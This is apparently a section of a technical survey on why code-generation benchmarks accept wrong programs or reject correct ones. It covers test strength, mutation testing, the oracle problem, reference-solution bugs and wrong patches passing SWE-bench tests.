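4. They dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output. Without this step, a program that always prints YES could pass some problems.

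Step 2 also removes many invalid inputs. On [2, 2], for example, one correct program may crash while another returns `None`, so step 2 discards the test. If all 30 programs give the same result on an invalid input, the test stays and may later reject a correct program that handles the input differently.

The drop from 62% to 4% is far too large to be chance, although the 4% is two programs out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. The high rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a wrong program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the tests, a million attempts will produce about ten that pass. The 30% for HumanEval likewise comes from a weak model with 200 attempts per problem, so it has little bearing on current models, which solve nearly all of the problems.

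The extra tests did much less to filter out slow programs. In the final version, 42% of the passing programs were correct but too slow. This is probably because the team made the tests by mutating inputs, and none of the listed mutations makes an input longer.

EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied the same idea to HumanEval. It mutates a set of starting inputs and runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues report that pass rates fell by 15% with 80 times as many tests. The prompts and models were unchanged, so the drop measures how many programs had passed only because the original tests were few.

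### Error rates with different denominators

The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on the solver as well as on the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 20% of wrong ones. If a weak model submits 5 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, the suite accepts the 5 correct programs and 19 of the wrong ones, so about 79% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model submits 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, the same suite accepts the 90 correct programs and 2 of the wrong ones, so only about 2% of the passing programs are wrong.

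Later work on contest problems therefore often measures a suite against a fixed collection of programs labelled correct or wrong. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct programs that pass, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong programs that fail. False rejections lower the first rate, and false acceptances lower the second. *CodeContests+* (2025), a rebuilt version of CodeContests, sampled 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem where it could, and used the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each. Its new tests did consistently better than the original ones. Because the labels come from contest judges, both rates measure agreement with the judges' own tests, which are usually much stronger than the suite being measured.

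The rates reported for LiveCodeBench are easy to mix up because some are shares of passing programs and others are shares of wrong programs. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site that runs its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the passing programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. In a separate comparison on 101 AtCoder problems, with 40 tests per problem, LiveCodeBench's suites rejected 78.9% of wrong human submissions and SAGA's rejected 93.4%.

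*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which has models repair programs with planted bugs, reports a much lower rate for LiveCodeBench. The team resubmitted to LeetCode 216 repairs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the reference solution, and LeetCode rejected four (1.85%). The team thinks the rate is low probably because a repair starts from a program that is already nearly correct, and the rejected repairs had indeed rewritten more of the code than necessary. The paper cites Ma and colleagues for a 6.5% false-acceptance rate on LiveCodeBench in ordinary code generation, but that number seems to be a mix-up. It is close to the 6.6% of wrong submissions that SAGA's strengthened suites missed, whereas LiveCodeBench's own suites missed 21%.

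Ma and colleagues also found that wrong programs written by models tend to fail in similar ways, while human mistakes are more varied, and that test suites built with language models miss more of the human mistakes. This matters less for a benchmark that only grades models, because its tests only need to catch models' mistakes. However, LiveCodeBench's suites missed many of those too, since the programs that LeetCode rejected were written by models.

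*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the share of wrong programs falls as tests are added, using two small models on CodeContests. It counted a program as correct if it passed the full suite. Of the programs that passed one randomly chosen test, 86.3% were wrong for the smaller model and 79.6% for the larger. With ten tests, the shares fell to 60.1% and 51.2%. These must be shares of the programs that passed rather than of all candidates, because ten tests eliminated 90% to 97% of all candidates.

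Orlanski and colleagues found that the choice of tests made little difference, with the rates typically varying by three to five percentage points across random selections. They conclude that wrong model-written code tends to fail broadly, so one test is about as good as another. This is convincing for most wrong programs from small models, which a few tests are enough to reject. But more than half of the programs that passed ten tests were still wrong, and for those the choice of further tests does matter. Any errors that the full suite misses would raise that share.

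### Coverage and mutation scores

Benchmark makers who have no collection of wrong submissions can instead measure *code coverage*, the share of the reference solution that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the statements that run at least once. Branch coverage also measures whether each decision in the code has gone both ways. BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that call many software libraries, reports an average branch coverage of 99%.

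Low coverage is a clear warning, since a test cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* has an optional step to avoid planting bugs in lines the tests do not reach. High coverage does not guarantee that the tests will catch a bug, as with the loop that starts at 0. The reference solution may also lack the code that a wrong submission gets wrong, in which case its coverage does not show whether the tests would catch that mistake.

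Coverage also doesn't measure whether tests check the results. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, cites Schuler and Zeller's example of a parser whose tests ran 83% of its statements without checking any of its results. He also cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who generated 31,000 test suites for five programs. Once they accounted for the number of tests in each suite, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to detect faults.

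Mutation testing alters the program, rather than the inputs, to measure how well tests detect errors. For the reference `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, three obvious mutants replace `-2` with `-1`, replace it with `-3`, or delete `set`. A test on [3, 1, 2] with expected output 2 detects the first two mutants, which return 3 and 1, but not the third, which also returns 2. Its mutation score is therefore two out of three, although its statement coverage is 100%.

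Some mutants cannot fail any test. In a loop that tracks the two highest values, changing `second < x` to `second <= x` has no effect, because the loop would only replace `second` with an equal number. Counting such an *equivalent mutant* as undetected makes the suite look weaker than it is. A score can also be too high, because a mutant that crashes fails even a test that checks nothing. A suite with hardly any real checks may therefore still detect many mutants.

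Hill checked the tests for his own program, which verifies files of evidence and rejects inconsistent ones, by deleting its 112 rejecting statements one at a time. For 75 of them, no test failed. After he repaired four defects that he had found by hand and added tests for them, the tests still caught only 39 of 119 deletions, up from 37 of 112. Writing a test for each remaining statement raised this to 112 of 119. These results come from a single program measured by its author, and the last gain follows partly from how he chose the new tests. Still, they suggest that a benchmark maker who adds a test for each wrong submission that users report may improve the suite very little.

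Standard mutants also differ from the mistakes that models make. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* sorts bugs into 23 kinds and reports that the default changes in two common mutation tools cover only 10. The other 13 include missing checks and variables that hide others of the same name. In a pilot study, leading models repaired at least 90% of the bugs made with such standard changes. A test suite could therefore detect every standard mutant and still miss subtler errors.

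### A matrix of programs and tests

If wrong submissions are available, we can use them to check which tests add something new. Luo and colleagues arrange the results in a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, where an entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Here are four wrong programs for the second-largest problem and five tests.

| Wrong program | [3, 1, 2] | [5, 5, 3] | [-1, -2, -3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [-1, -1, -2] |
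|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete one copy of the largest value, return the new largest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loop from 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `sorted(set(xs))[1]` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last program returns the second-smallest distinct value, which is right only if the list has exactly three distinct values.

All of these programs pass the test on [3, 1, 2], so it catches none of them. The first two programs have identical rows because they make the same mistake in different code. The column for [-1, -1, -2] is the sum of the columns for [5, 5, 3] and [-1, -2, -3], so those two results determine the third.

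The *rank* of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a sum of multiples of the others. Counting rows instead gives the same number. The rank here is 3, and the columns for [5, 5, 3], [-1, -2, -3] and [1, 2, 3, 4] are one such set. Luo and colleagues show that as many tests as the rank are enough to distinguish all the failure patterns in the matrix. Each remaining column is a sum of multiples of the chosen ones, so a program that passes all the chosen tests, and so has 0 in those columns, must have 0 in every other column too. Similarly, two programs with the same results on the chosen tests have the same results on all of them.

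The rank is only an upper limit on the number of tests needed. Tests used for grading must reject the wrong programs but need not tell them apart, and [-1, -1, -2] alone rejects all four. The rank also doesn't show what is missing from the matrix. A loop that starts both values at -1000 instead of 0 passes all five tests but wrongly returns -1000 on [5, -2000]. This program would add a row of zeros to the matrix and leave the rank at 3.

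Luo and colleagues use the matrix mainly to choose wrong programs for TC-Bench, a benchmark that grades methods of generating tests. For each problem, they pick as many wrong programs as the matrix's rank, with rows that overlap as little as possible. They leave out programs that fail more than 80% of the tests. They also leave out problems whose matrix has a column of ones, like the one for [-1, -1, -2], because a method could then get full marks with one lucky test. TC-Bench contains 877 problems and a total of 9,347 wrong programs.

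This selection greatly changes the scores. On a sample of 100 problems, tests generated in LiveCodeBench's style rejected nearly 100% of all the collected wrong programs but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. On the full benchmark, the best combination tested, Claude Sonnet 4 with the HardTests method, rejected 63%. TC-Bench deliberately leaves out wrong programs that are easy to catch, so the remaining 37% is not an estimate of how many wrong submissions would pass in practice. But as models improve and stop making easily caught mistakes, the programs they submit may come to resemble TC-Bench more than the full collection.

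### Comparing the output with the expected answer

After running a submission, the harness checks whether its output is correct. The strictest rule requires the output to match the expected answer character by character. This suits a problem whose answer is a single whole number, but it rejects a correct program that prints an extra space. Li and colleagues therefore ignored differences in spacing and capitalization, and accepted decimal numbers within 0.00001 of the expected value.

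Loose rules can also accept wrong programs. If the right answer is 0.000004, a program that prints 0 is within that tolerance. If the task is to convert text to capitals, a comparison that ignores case accepts a program that outputs the text unchanged. Setting the rules separately for each problem could avoid such errors, but these rules are hard to extract automatically from thousands of prompts. Li and colleagues checked passing programs and found none that had passed because of the loose rules.

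Many problems have several right answers that look nothing alike. Suppose the task is to find two different positions in a list whose numbers add up to a target. For the list [1, 4, 5, 8] and the target 9, positions 0 and 3 are right (1 + 8), and so are positions 1 and 2 (4 + 5). If the expected output is "0 3", any comparison of the two texts rejects the correct answer "1 2". The remedy is a *checker*, a program that tests whether an answer meets the requirements instead of whether it matches a stored one:

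```python
def check(xs, target, i, j):
    n = len(xs)
    return (0 <= i < n and 0 <= j < n
            and i != j and xs[i] + xs[j] == target)
```

This checker accepts both answers, in either order. A checker must be written as carefully as the reference solution. Without the two range conditions, this one would accept positions -1 and 3 for the target 16. Python treats -1 as the last position, so the submission would have used the same 8 twice. A checker that required `i < j` would reject "2 1", although the prompt doesn't specify an order. *CodeHacker* replaced weak checkers in existing datasets to avoid such wrong verdicts.

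*CodeContests+* points out that CodeContests has no such checkers. Li and colleagues knew that some problems had several right answers, and they used human solutions to estimate how many. They assumed that a problem had several right answers if, on some test, correct human solutions gave at least five different outputs, or if two different outputs each came from more than one solution. About a quarter of their validation problems met this condition. For these, they accepted only the most common human output, so a correct program with a less common answer failed. They acknowledge that this can underestimate a model's performance. They also tried accepting any output that a human solution had produced, but this led to significantly more false acceptances. Their 4% figure does not count correct programs that were rejected, because they examined only programs that had passed.

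In *interactive* problems, the program's next input depends on its last output, so testing requires an *interactor* that exchanges messages with the submission and then gives the verdict. *AutoCode* includes an interactor, whereas Luo and colleagues removed interactive problems and problems with several right answers from TC-Bench. Removing them makes the verdicts more reliable, but the benchmark covers fewer kinds of problem.

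### Time limits

Only large inputs can expose programs that are too slow for a contest. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated such inputs for CodeContests to train models to write faster code. The original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, too little to distinguish fast programs from slow ones.

For each problem, a language model wrote ten generators, and the team drew 15 candidate tests from each generator. They kept a test only if correct human solutions agreed on the output. The new tests exposed wrong programs that had passed the old ones, including some human solutions labelled correct. But Chambon and colleagues note that when a program fails a new test, the program may be wrong, the test may be invalid, or the whole problem may be unsuitable, for instance because it has several right answers. They discarded all doubtful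 tests, solutions and problems. Of 12,275 problems, 2,723 remained, with 430,215 new tests for correctness and 352,740 large ones for speed.

Large inputs can also make correct programs time out, so Chambon and colleagues removed tests with too many timeouts. They also separated correctness from speed. To count as correct, a program must pass all the correctness tests and must not crash or give a wrong answer on a large input, but it may time out on one.

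Whether a program finishes in time also depends on the machine. When the team reran unchanged programs on the busy computers used for training, a program's speed ranking among human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentile points. They switched to separate machines that isolate each run. On a shared machine, a correct program close to the time limit could pass on one run and fail on the next.

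Timeouts can also weaken a test suite. Luo and colleagues ran correct programs on generated tests to remove invalid ones. Slow correct programs timed out on many valid but difficult tests, so the filter discarded those tests too. They eventually chose eight correct programs per problem at random from the fastest 20%.

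## Tests whose expected answers come from the reference solution

### The oracle problem

A generator can produce a million test inputs in seconds, but each one needs a correct expected output before it can be used as a test. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. To confirm that the function should return false for 1900, a tester must already know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious.

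Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one. They sorted the oracles by what they call the *source of authority*, meaning what someone could cite to defend a verdict. The table lists their seven sources, with an example of how each could justify the answer "false" for 1900.

| Source of authority | Justification for "false" | Studies using it as main source |
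|---|---|---|
| A specification | A written rule about leap years | 35 |
| The code under test, or its existing tests | The function returns false today | 17 |
| The language model's own knowledge | The model recalls that 1900 was not a leap year | 17 |
| A person's criteria | A reviewer judges the answer to be right | 7 |
| A separate implementation | Another leap-year function also returns false | 5 |
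| An earlier version of the program | The previous release returned false | 2 |
| General signs of failure | The function did not crash | 0 |

Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of a test's expected answers limits how much its verdict should be trusted. Their claim is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates. They add that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested implementation.

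A test whose expected answer comes from the reference solution fits two rows of the table. The reference is a separate implementation from the submission, so a disagreement between them may reveal a bug in the submission. But when the same test is applied to the reference itself, the expected answer comes from the code under test. Mughal and Bilal note that such an oracle catches later changes to the code but misses any bug already there.

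### Recording the reference's output

Benchmark makers who need many expected answers often get them in four steps:

1. They choose inputs by hand, by mutation or with a generator.
2. They run the reference solution on each input and record its output.
3. They turn each input and output into a test that requires exactly that output.
4. They run the reference on the finished suite and drop any test that it fails.

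EvalPlus extended HumanEval in roughly this way. In Python, the core of the procedure takes two lines:

```python
tests = [(xs, reference(xs)) for xs in inputs]
assert all(reference(xs) == expected for xs, expected in tests)
```

The second line checks the reference only against its own outputs. If the reference returned 7 for every list, every recorded answer would be 7 and the reference would pass every test. The procedure guarantees that the reference is in A(T), the set of programs that pass, whether or not it is in C, the set of correct programs, so passing is no evidence of correctness.

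The check can fail only if the program behaves differently on two runs, for example because its output contains a random number or the current time. It is worth doing to catch such cases. *TestSuiteBench* runs each suite on the reference three times and removes the tests whose results change.

The same check is more informative if the expected answers don't come from the reference. Suppose someone works out from the prompt that [5, 5, 3] should give 3, and the reference also returns 3. Because the two answers were reached separately, their agreement is some evidence that both are right. If they disagreed, at least one would be wrong, and the author would know to investigate.

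### What the tests inherit

Suppose the reference solution for the second-largest problem were the loop that starts at 0. On [-1, -2, -3] the loop returns 0, so the recorded test requires 0. The test falsely rejects the correct program `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which returns -2, and falsely accepts a submission with the same bug as the reference. Adding more lists with a negative second-largest value would only add more wrong tests. Real reference solutions do contain bugs, and EvalPlus's developers found some in HumanEval.

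A language model that sees buggy code can write tests that accept the bug, even if it doesn't copy the code's output. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a model write tests for 24 buggy programs. When the model saw only a short description of each task, its tests caught 7 of the 24. When it also saw the buggy code, they caught none, because the model took the buggy behaviour as intended. Tests based on a list of rules for each task caught all 24, whether or not the model saw the code. A benchmark maker who shows a model the reference solution and asks it to write tests therefore runs the same risk as one who records the solution's outputs.

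Incidental behaviour gets into tests the same way. For *TestSuiteBench*, a coding agent wrote each task's specification from the reference program's tests. A manual check found that 20 of the 165 specifications mentioned the exact place in the source code where an error occurred. In one example, the output had to include "panicked at src/main.rs:24:40", which means the program crashed at line 24, column 40 of that file. Another program would almost never crash at the same spot, so it would have to print a false location to comply. The researchers replaced the locations with a placeholder and removed the tests that checked them.

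Those tests would have had excellent mutation scores, because the error location in every mutant of these programs differed from the original's and a single test could detect them all. The researchers acknowledge that their specifications, tests and mutants all inherit the reference's bugs and incidental behaviour, and that subtler cases may remain.

The reference may also omit something the prompt requires, such as returning `None` for [9, 9], and crash instead. Recording that result produces a test that requires a crash. If the maker skips inputs that crash the reference, no test covers the requirement, and step 4 deletes any correct test someone adds by hand.

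### Tests drawn from the submission

ScenEval (Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) is a collection of 12,864 Java tasks from textbooks, a tutorial site and Stack Overflow. For each task, the tool EvoSuite examines the reference solution's code and generates tests with expected outputs. The researchers then remove any test that the reference fails.

They argue that such tests can reveal *omission errors*, which they define as defects within the domain that the reference solution covers. An example is a submission that fails to handle repeated values as the reference does. The tests cannot reveal *commission errors*, in which the submission does something beyond that domain, such as running malicious code. A small example shows why:

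```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if len(xs) == 17:
        return 0
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

The reference has no special case for lists of 17 numbers, so nothing in it would lead EvoSuite to generate one. Ghosh Paul and colleagues therefore run EvoSuite a second time, on the submission. The tool now finds the branch for 17 numbers, generates a list of that length and records 0 as the expected output. The researchers remove any test that the submission fails, then run the rest on the reference. The reference fails this test because it returns the actual second-largest number, which exposes the difference. A submission counts as correct only if both programs pass both sets of tests.

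The second set adds inputs chosen by looking at the submission's code, but the verdict still depends on whether the submission and the reference agree. If both crash on [9, 9] although the prompt asks for `None`, the crash counts as correct under either set. If the submission returns `None` and the reference crashes, the second set is likely to include [9, 9], because the submission has a branch for it, and the correct submission then fails. The extra tests can therefore cause false rejections as well as prevent false acceptances. They also differ between submissions, so two models are no longer tested on the same suite.

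By this criterion, ChatGPT solved 75.6% of the textbook tasks and 67.1% of those from Stack Overflow. The Stack Overflow tasks may be harder, but their reference solutions are also less reliable. Ghosh Paul and colleagues left those solutions unedited and describe them as untested, with little quality control beyond users' votes and comments. A program that improved on a faulty Stack Overflow answer would have counted as wrong, so faulty references may explain part of the gap.

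### Agreement among several solutions

One remedy is to accept an expected answer only if several solutions produce it. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) used this method for 255 of their 1,651 contest problems because those 255 had too few tests. A language model proposed new inputs, and the researchers kept each one only if three independent human solutions gave the same output. Li and colleagues had earlier required 30 solutions to agree for CodeContests.

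Suppose each of three solutions has a 5% chance of being wrong on some tricky kind of input. If the mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together only once in 8,000 cases, and even then their wrong answers may differ. But if the mistake comes from a misleading sentence in the prompt, all three authors may misread it the same way, and the chance that all three solutions are wrong could be close to 5%.

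Agreement between solutions is therefore more reliable when the solutions are more independent. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference first, comparison among existing implementations second, and consensus among programs written by one model last. Some recent systems rely on this weakest kind, although a model that misunderstands a task once may well misunderstand it again.

Requiring solutions to agree also removes useful tests. With the same 5% chance of independent error, three solutions are all correct on about 86% of the tricky inputs, and the filter discards nearly all the rest. Thirty solutions are all correct on only 21%. Adding solutions makes the remaining answers more likely to be correct, but it also removes more of the inputs on which programs tend to fail. The filter does have the benefit of removing inputs such as [9, 9], on which correct programs may differ.

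### Checking against a slow program

New problems have no collection of accepted solutions to compare. Their makers can instead write a second program that is simple but slow, and see whether it agrees with the reference on small inputs. For the second-largest problem, it could look for a number that has exactly one distinct larger value in the list:

```python
def slow_second_largest(xs):
    for x in xs:
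        if len({y for y in xs if y > x}) == 1:
            return x
```

This follows the definition directly and does not sort, so it is unlikely to share a programming mistake with the reference. It may need 40 billion comparisons for a list of 200,000 numbers, but lists of five or six numbers are enough to reveal many errors. On [9, 9] it returns `None` while the reference crashes, which would alert the author to a case the prompt does not specify.

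*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) changes known contest problems so that the original algorithm no longer works, for instance by adding updates to data that used to be fixed. Each changed problem needs a new reference solution, and the researchers accept the problem only if that solution agrees with a *brute-force* program, which uses a simple exhaustive method. Of the 865 candidates that reached this check, 139 (16%) failed, though in some cases the brute-force program may have been the wrong one. All 139 would have passed if the researchers had checked the new references only against outputs recorded from those same references.

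Agreement on small inputs does not rule out errors that appear only on large ones, such as a sum that exceeds the largest number a variable can hold. Both programs may also be based on the same misreading of the prompt. Even when the reference is correct, the tests can be weak, as they were for a *knapsack problem* in AlgoBench. The task is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. One shortcut is to keep taking the item with the most value per unit of weight. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The shortcut takes the first item, which leaves no room for another, so the total value is 9. Taking the other two items instead gives 14. Song and colleagues designed the problem to defeat this shortcut, but the models' submissions used it and passed the functional tests in every sampled run.

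### Writing the tests from a specification

The remaining remedy is to work out the expected answers from a description of the intended behaviour, without looking at any program's output. Haeri and Ghelichi measured how much the description matters. In their experiments, one model writes a function from a short description, and a second model writes tests for it. The second model writes some tests from the short description alone, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. It writes others from the description plus a list of about five rules, with one test per rule. For example, one rule for a function that limits a number to the range from `lo` to `hi` is that it must raise an error if `lo` is greater than `hi`. The model that writes the function never sees the rules.

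One experiment used eight utilities from Python's standard library, such as functions that shorten text or split a command line into arguments. The descriptions were vague and the functions had neutral names, to keep the models from recalling the library's code. Checking the 32 programs against the real library functions showed that 15 were buggy and 17 were correct. The testing model wrote two test suites for each comparison.

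| Basis for the tests | Buggy programs caught | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Description and rules | 100% | 0% |
| Description, with an instruction to test edge cases | 83% | 68% |
| Instruction to maximise code coverage | 37% | 0% |

Without the rules, the testing model had to guess details such as how the library treats repeated spaces. It often guessed wrong and rejected programs that matched the library.

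A high detection rate means little unless correct programs pass. In a similar experiment with four utilities for handling version numbers, the tests written without rules caught every buggy program only because they rejected every program, including the correct ones. Wrong expected answers may also account for a little of the 100% in the table. About 6% of the expected answers written from the rules were also wrong, yet no correct program failed. Presumably those answers were for functions that no model had written correctly, so some buggy programs may have failed only because the tests were wrong.

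The advantage comes mainly from the content of the rules. In the main experiment, tests based on the rules caught all 30 buggy programs, and tests based on the same content in a single paragraph caught 27. When the testing model had to plan its tests systematically but received no specification, it caught only 2. The rules did not help on HumanEval, whose prompts already state most of what matters. There, the rule-based tests caught 13 of the 22 buggy programs and the comparison tests caught 14.

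Somebody therefore still has to know the right behaviour. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model derive the rules from the short description. The resulting tests rejected no correct programs but caught only 47% of the bugs, because the model restated what the description already covered. When they asked it to focus on errors and boundary cases, its tests caught every bug but rejected 33% of the correct programs. For a function that reads Roman numerals, for example, the model invented a rule that rejected lower-case input such as "iv".

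Many of the programs in these experiments were "buggy" because they lacked behaviour that their description did not mention. If a benchmark borrowed this method, with such a description as its prompt and the rules used only in its tests, it would reject programs for failing requirements that solvers could not have known about. The prompt would also need to include the rules.

### Large specifications

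A test suite can easily cover five rules for a small function, but the specifications in *TestSuiteBench* describe whole command-line programs and have a median length of about 5,600 words. Of the six coding agents that wrote test suites from these specifications, Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score, 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. The other four scored below 40%.

The agents' tests missed mutants mainly because of the inputs they chose, not because of wrong expected answers. On average, 88% of the agents' tests passed on the reference program, and 96% of Claude Opus 5's did. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the finished reference program removed the oracle problem, since it could look up any output it was unsure of. The share of its tests that passed on the reference rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only went from 37.7% to 38.1%, because it still did not try the inputs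 that would have exposed the mutants.

For example, one program searches for a pattern in files and must accept several files at once. One mutant ignores the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested with a single file and missed the bug, whereas Claude Opus 5 used two and caught it. A check can also be too vague. Another mutant produces a setup script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 requested that script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

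The results show that an agent can write tests that are nearly all valid and still leave many requirements unchecked. A benchmark maker who looks only at whether the tests pass on the reference solution would not notice the gaps. The scores do not mean that the agents' tests would miss about half of all real bugs, because the researchers built the mutants to be hard to catch. Of these mutants, 73% are each detected by exactly one reference test. The researchers also kept only mutants that their target reference tests detected, so the reference suite scores 100% by construction.

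### When the reference is the specification

Recording the reference's output is the right way to get the expected answers when the task is to reproduce an existing program's behavior. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its user documentation and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can use any programming language and run the original, but it cannot read the original's code or access the internet. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

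Here the intended behaviour is whatever the original program does. If the original crashes on [9, 9], a faithful copy should crash too. Someone replacing an old tool may likewise need the new one to reproduce its quirks. Because the reference is correct by definition, passing its own tests does show that the expected answers are right.

An agent writes the tests by running the original program on varied inputs and recording what it prints, its exit code and the files it creates. The agent can read the source code, and it adds tests to reach lines that earlier ones missed. The median task has 770 tests. Yang and colleagues drop any test that the original does not pass consistently, and any test that a dummy program passes, since a test that only checks for a clean exit would accept almost any program. Before they added an automatic check for weak tests, a dummy program passed an average of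 18.5% of the tests in a task. With the check, it passed 3.7%, and they removed those tests too.

Recorded answers can still be unfair if the solver cannot discover them. Yang and colleagues argue that the solver can find any expected behaviour by running the same command on the original program, but the solver must first know which command to run. Their audit of all 200 tasks found no tests of options or sub-commands missing from the documentation, but the critique *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives a counterexample. The tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data, use two sub-commands that the solver's documentation does not mention. The agent that wrote the tests could find them in the source code, but the solver would have to guess their names.

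The audit also looked for tests that depend on implementation details, such as the precision of decimal numbers, and found none. But *TestSuiteBench*, which took its reference programs and tests from ProgramBench, found that some of the original tests expected crashes at particular source lines. A solver can discover the crash message by making the original program crash, so the test is fair in Yang and colleagues' sense, but reproducing the message shows nothing about the solver's ability to rebuild software.

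A few bad tests can greatly affect the resolve rate. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested resolved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Most of those failures probably occurred because large programs are hard to rebuild, but even a much better model would almost never resolve a task like seqtk.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks of the same kind, built through a more elaborate process. Vetto builds such tasks, so it has an interest in presenting its process as an improvement. It says that an audit of the original dataset found duplicate tests, faulty environments, exploitable scoring and problems with fairness. For each task, five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts, and a further stage removes duplicates. Other agents then look for leaked source code and poor tests, and repair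 what they can. Human reviewers handle unclear cases and make the final decisions.

Removing duplicate tests changes the average share of tests passed, because an easy test with ten copies no longer counts ten times. It does not change which programs resolve a task, since a program that passes one copy passes them all. The test-writing agents can still read the source code, so the later reviews have to catch any test of a command that the solver could not have discovered.

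## Wrong patches that pass in repository benchmarks

Repository benchmarks such as SWE-bench grade a submission with tests that a developer wrote for one fix. Years before today's coding agents, researchers in *automated program repair* (building tools that fix bugs without human help) found that a patch can pass a project's tests and still be wrong.

### Repair tools that overfitted their tests

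GenProg, an automatic repair tool, alters a faulty program in many ways and keeps a version that passes the whole test suite. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 bugs.

For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some test scripts had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which signals no error, and had ignored its output. For the other 18 bugs, some GenProg patches gave the right outputs on the test inputs, but nearly all of these were wrong too. Of the 110 such patches that Qi and colleagues analysed, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Such a deletion can pass the tests because often only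 one test reveals the bug and few tests check the deleted code. Some patches also removed useful features or introduced security holes.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to show how little the search achieved. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for 3. They also reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its wrong patches, and it produced no patches.

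A patch that fits the tests but not the intended behaviour is *overfitted*. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) graded patches with a separate test suite, because earlier evaluations had used the same tests that the repair tool used to produce the patch and so could not detect overfitting. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

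SWE-bench hides its evaluation tests from the solver, so an agent cannot try patches against them until one passes, as GenProg did. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, therefore caution that the older findings may not apply. But even when the tests are hidden, a wrong patch still passes if none of them triggers its mistake.

### Why a pull request's tests miss wrong patches

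Developers who fix a bug usually add a test to confirm the fix works and to catch the bug if it returns. They know how their fix works, and other people review the code, so the test does not have to rule out every mistake someone else might make.

In a task from the plotting library seaborn, a wrong patch passed the developer's test. The task was to make a function that fits a curve to data points (x, y) handle missing values, and the test has missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. It passes the test but fails if only x has a missing value, which is surely common in real data. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the mistake by adding a test for that case.

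The harness also runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file and still pass. Wang and colleagues ran every test file in the repository on the passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. Between 7.2% and 8.4% of each agent's passing patches failed a test that the gold patch passed. In one Django task, a patch changed how the framework encodes session data, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result.

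This repair takes little work because nobody has to write new tests. But Wang and colleagues had to set aside failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, and they reran the failing tests 20 times on the gold patch to exclude unstable ones.

### Reading the patches by hand

The most direct way to find wrong patches is to read them. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) did this for 251 passing patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, which then topped the SWE-bench leaderboard. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch and the issue.

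They concluded that 78 patches (31%) had passed because of weak tests. Of these, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. For another 82 patches (33%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Removing both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

The 8.5-point drop overstates the effect of weak tests, since a solution copied from the issue still fixes the bug. Weak tests explain about 3.4 points, from 78 patches out of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. The 82 leaked solutions explain 3.6 points. The remaining 1.5 points come from 35 patches that the team never reviewed because it could not confirm from their logs that every test had passed.

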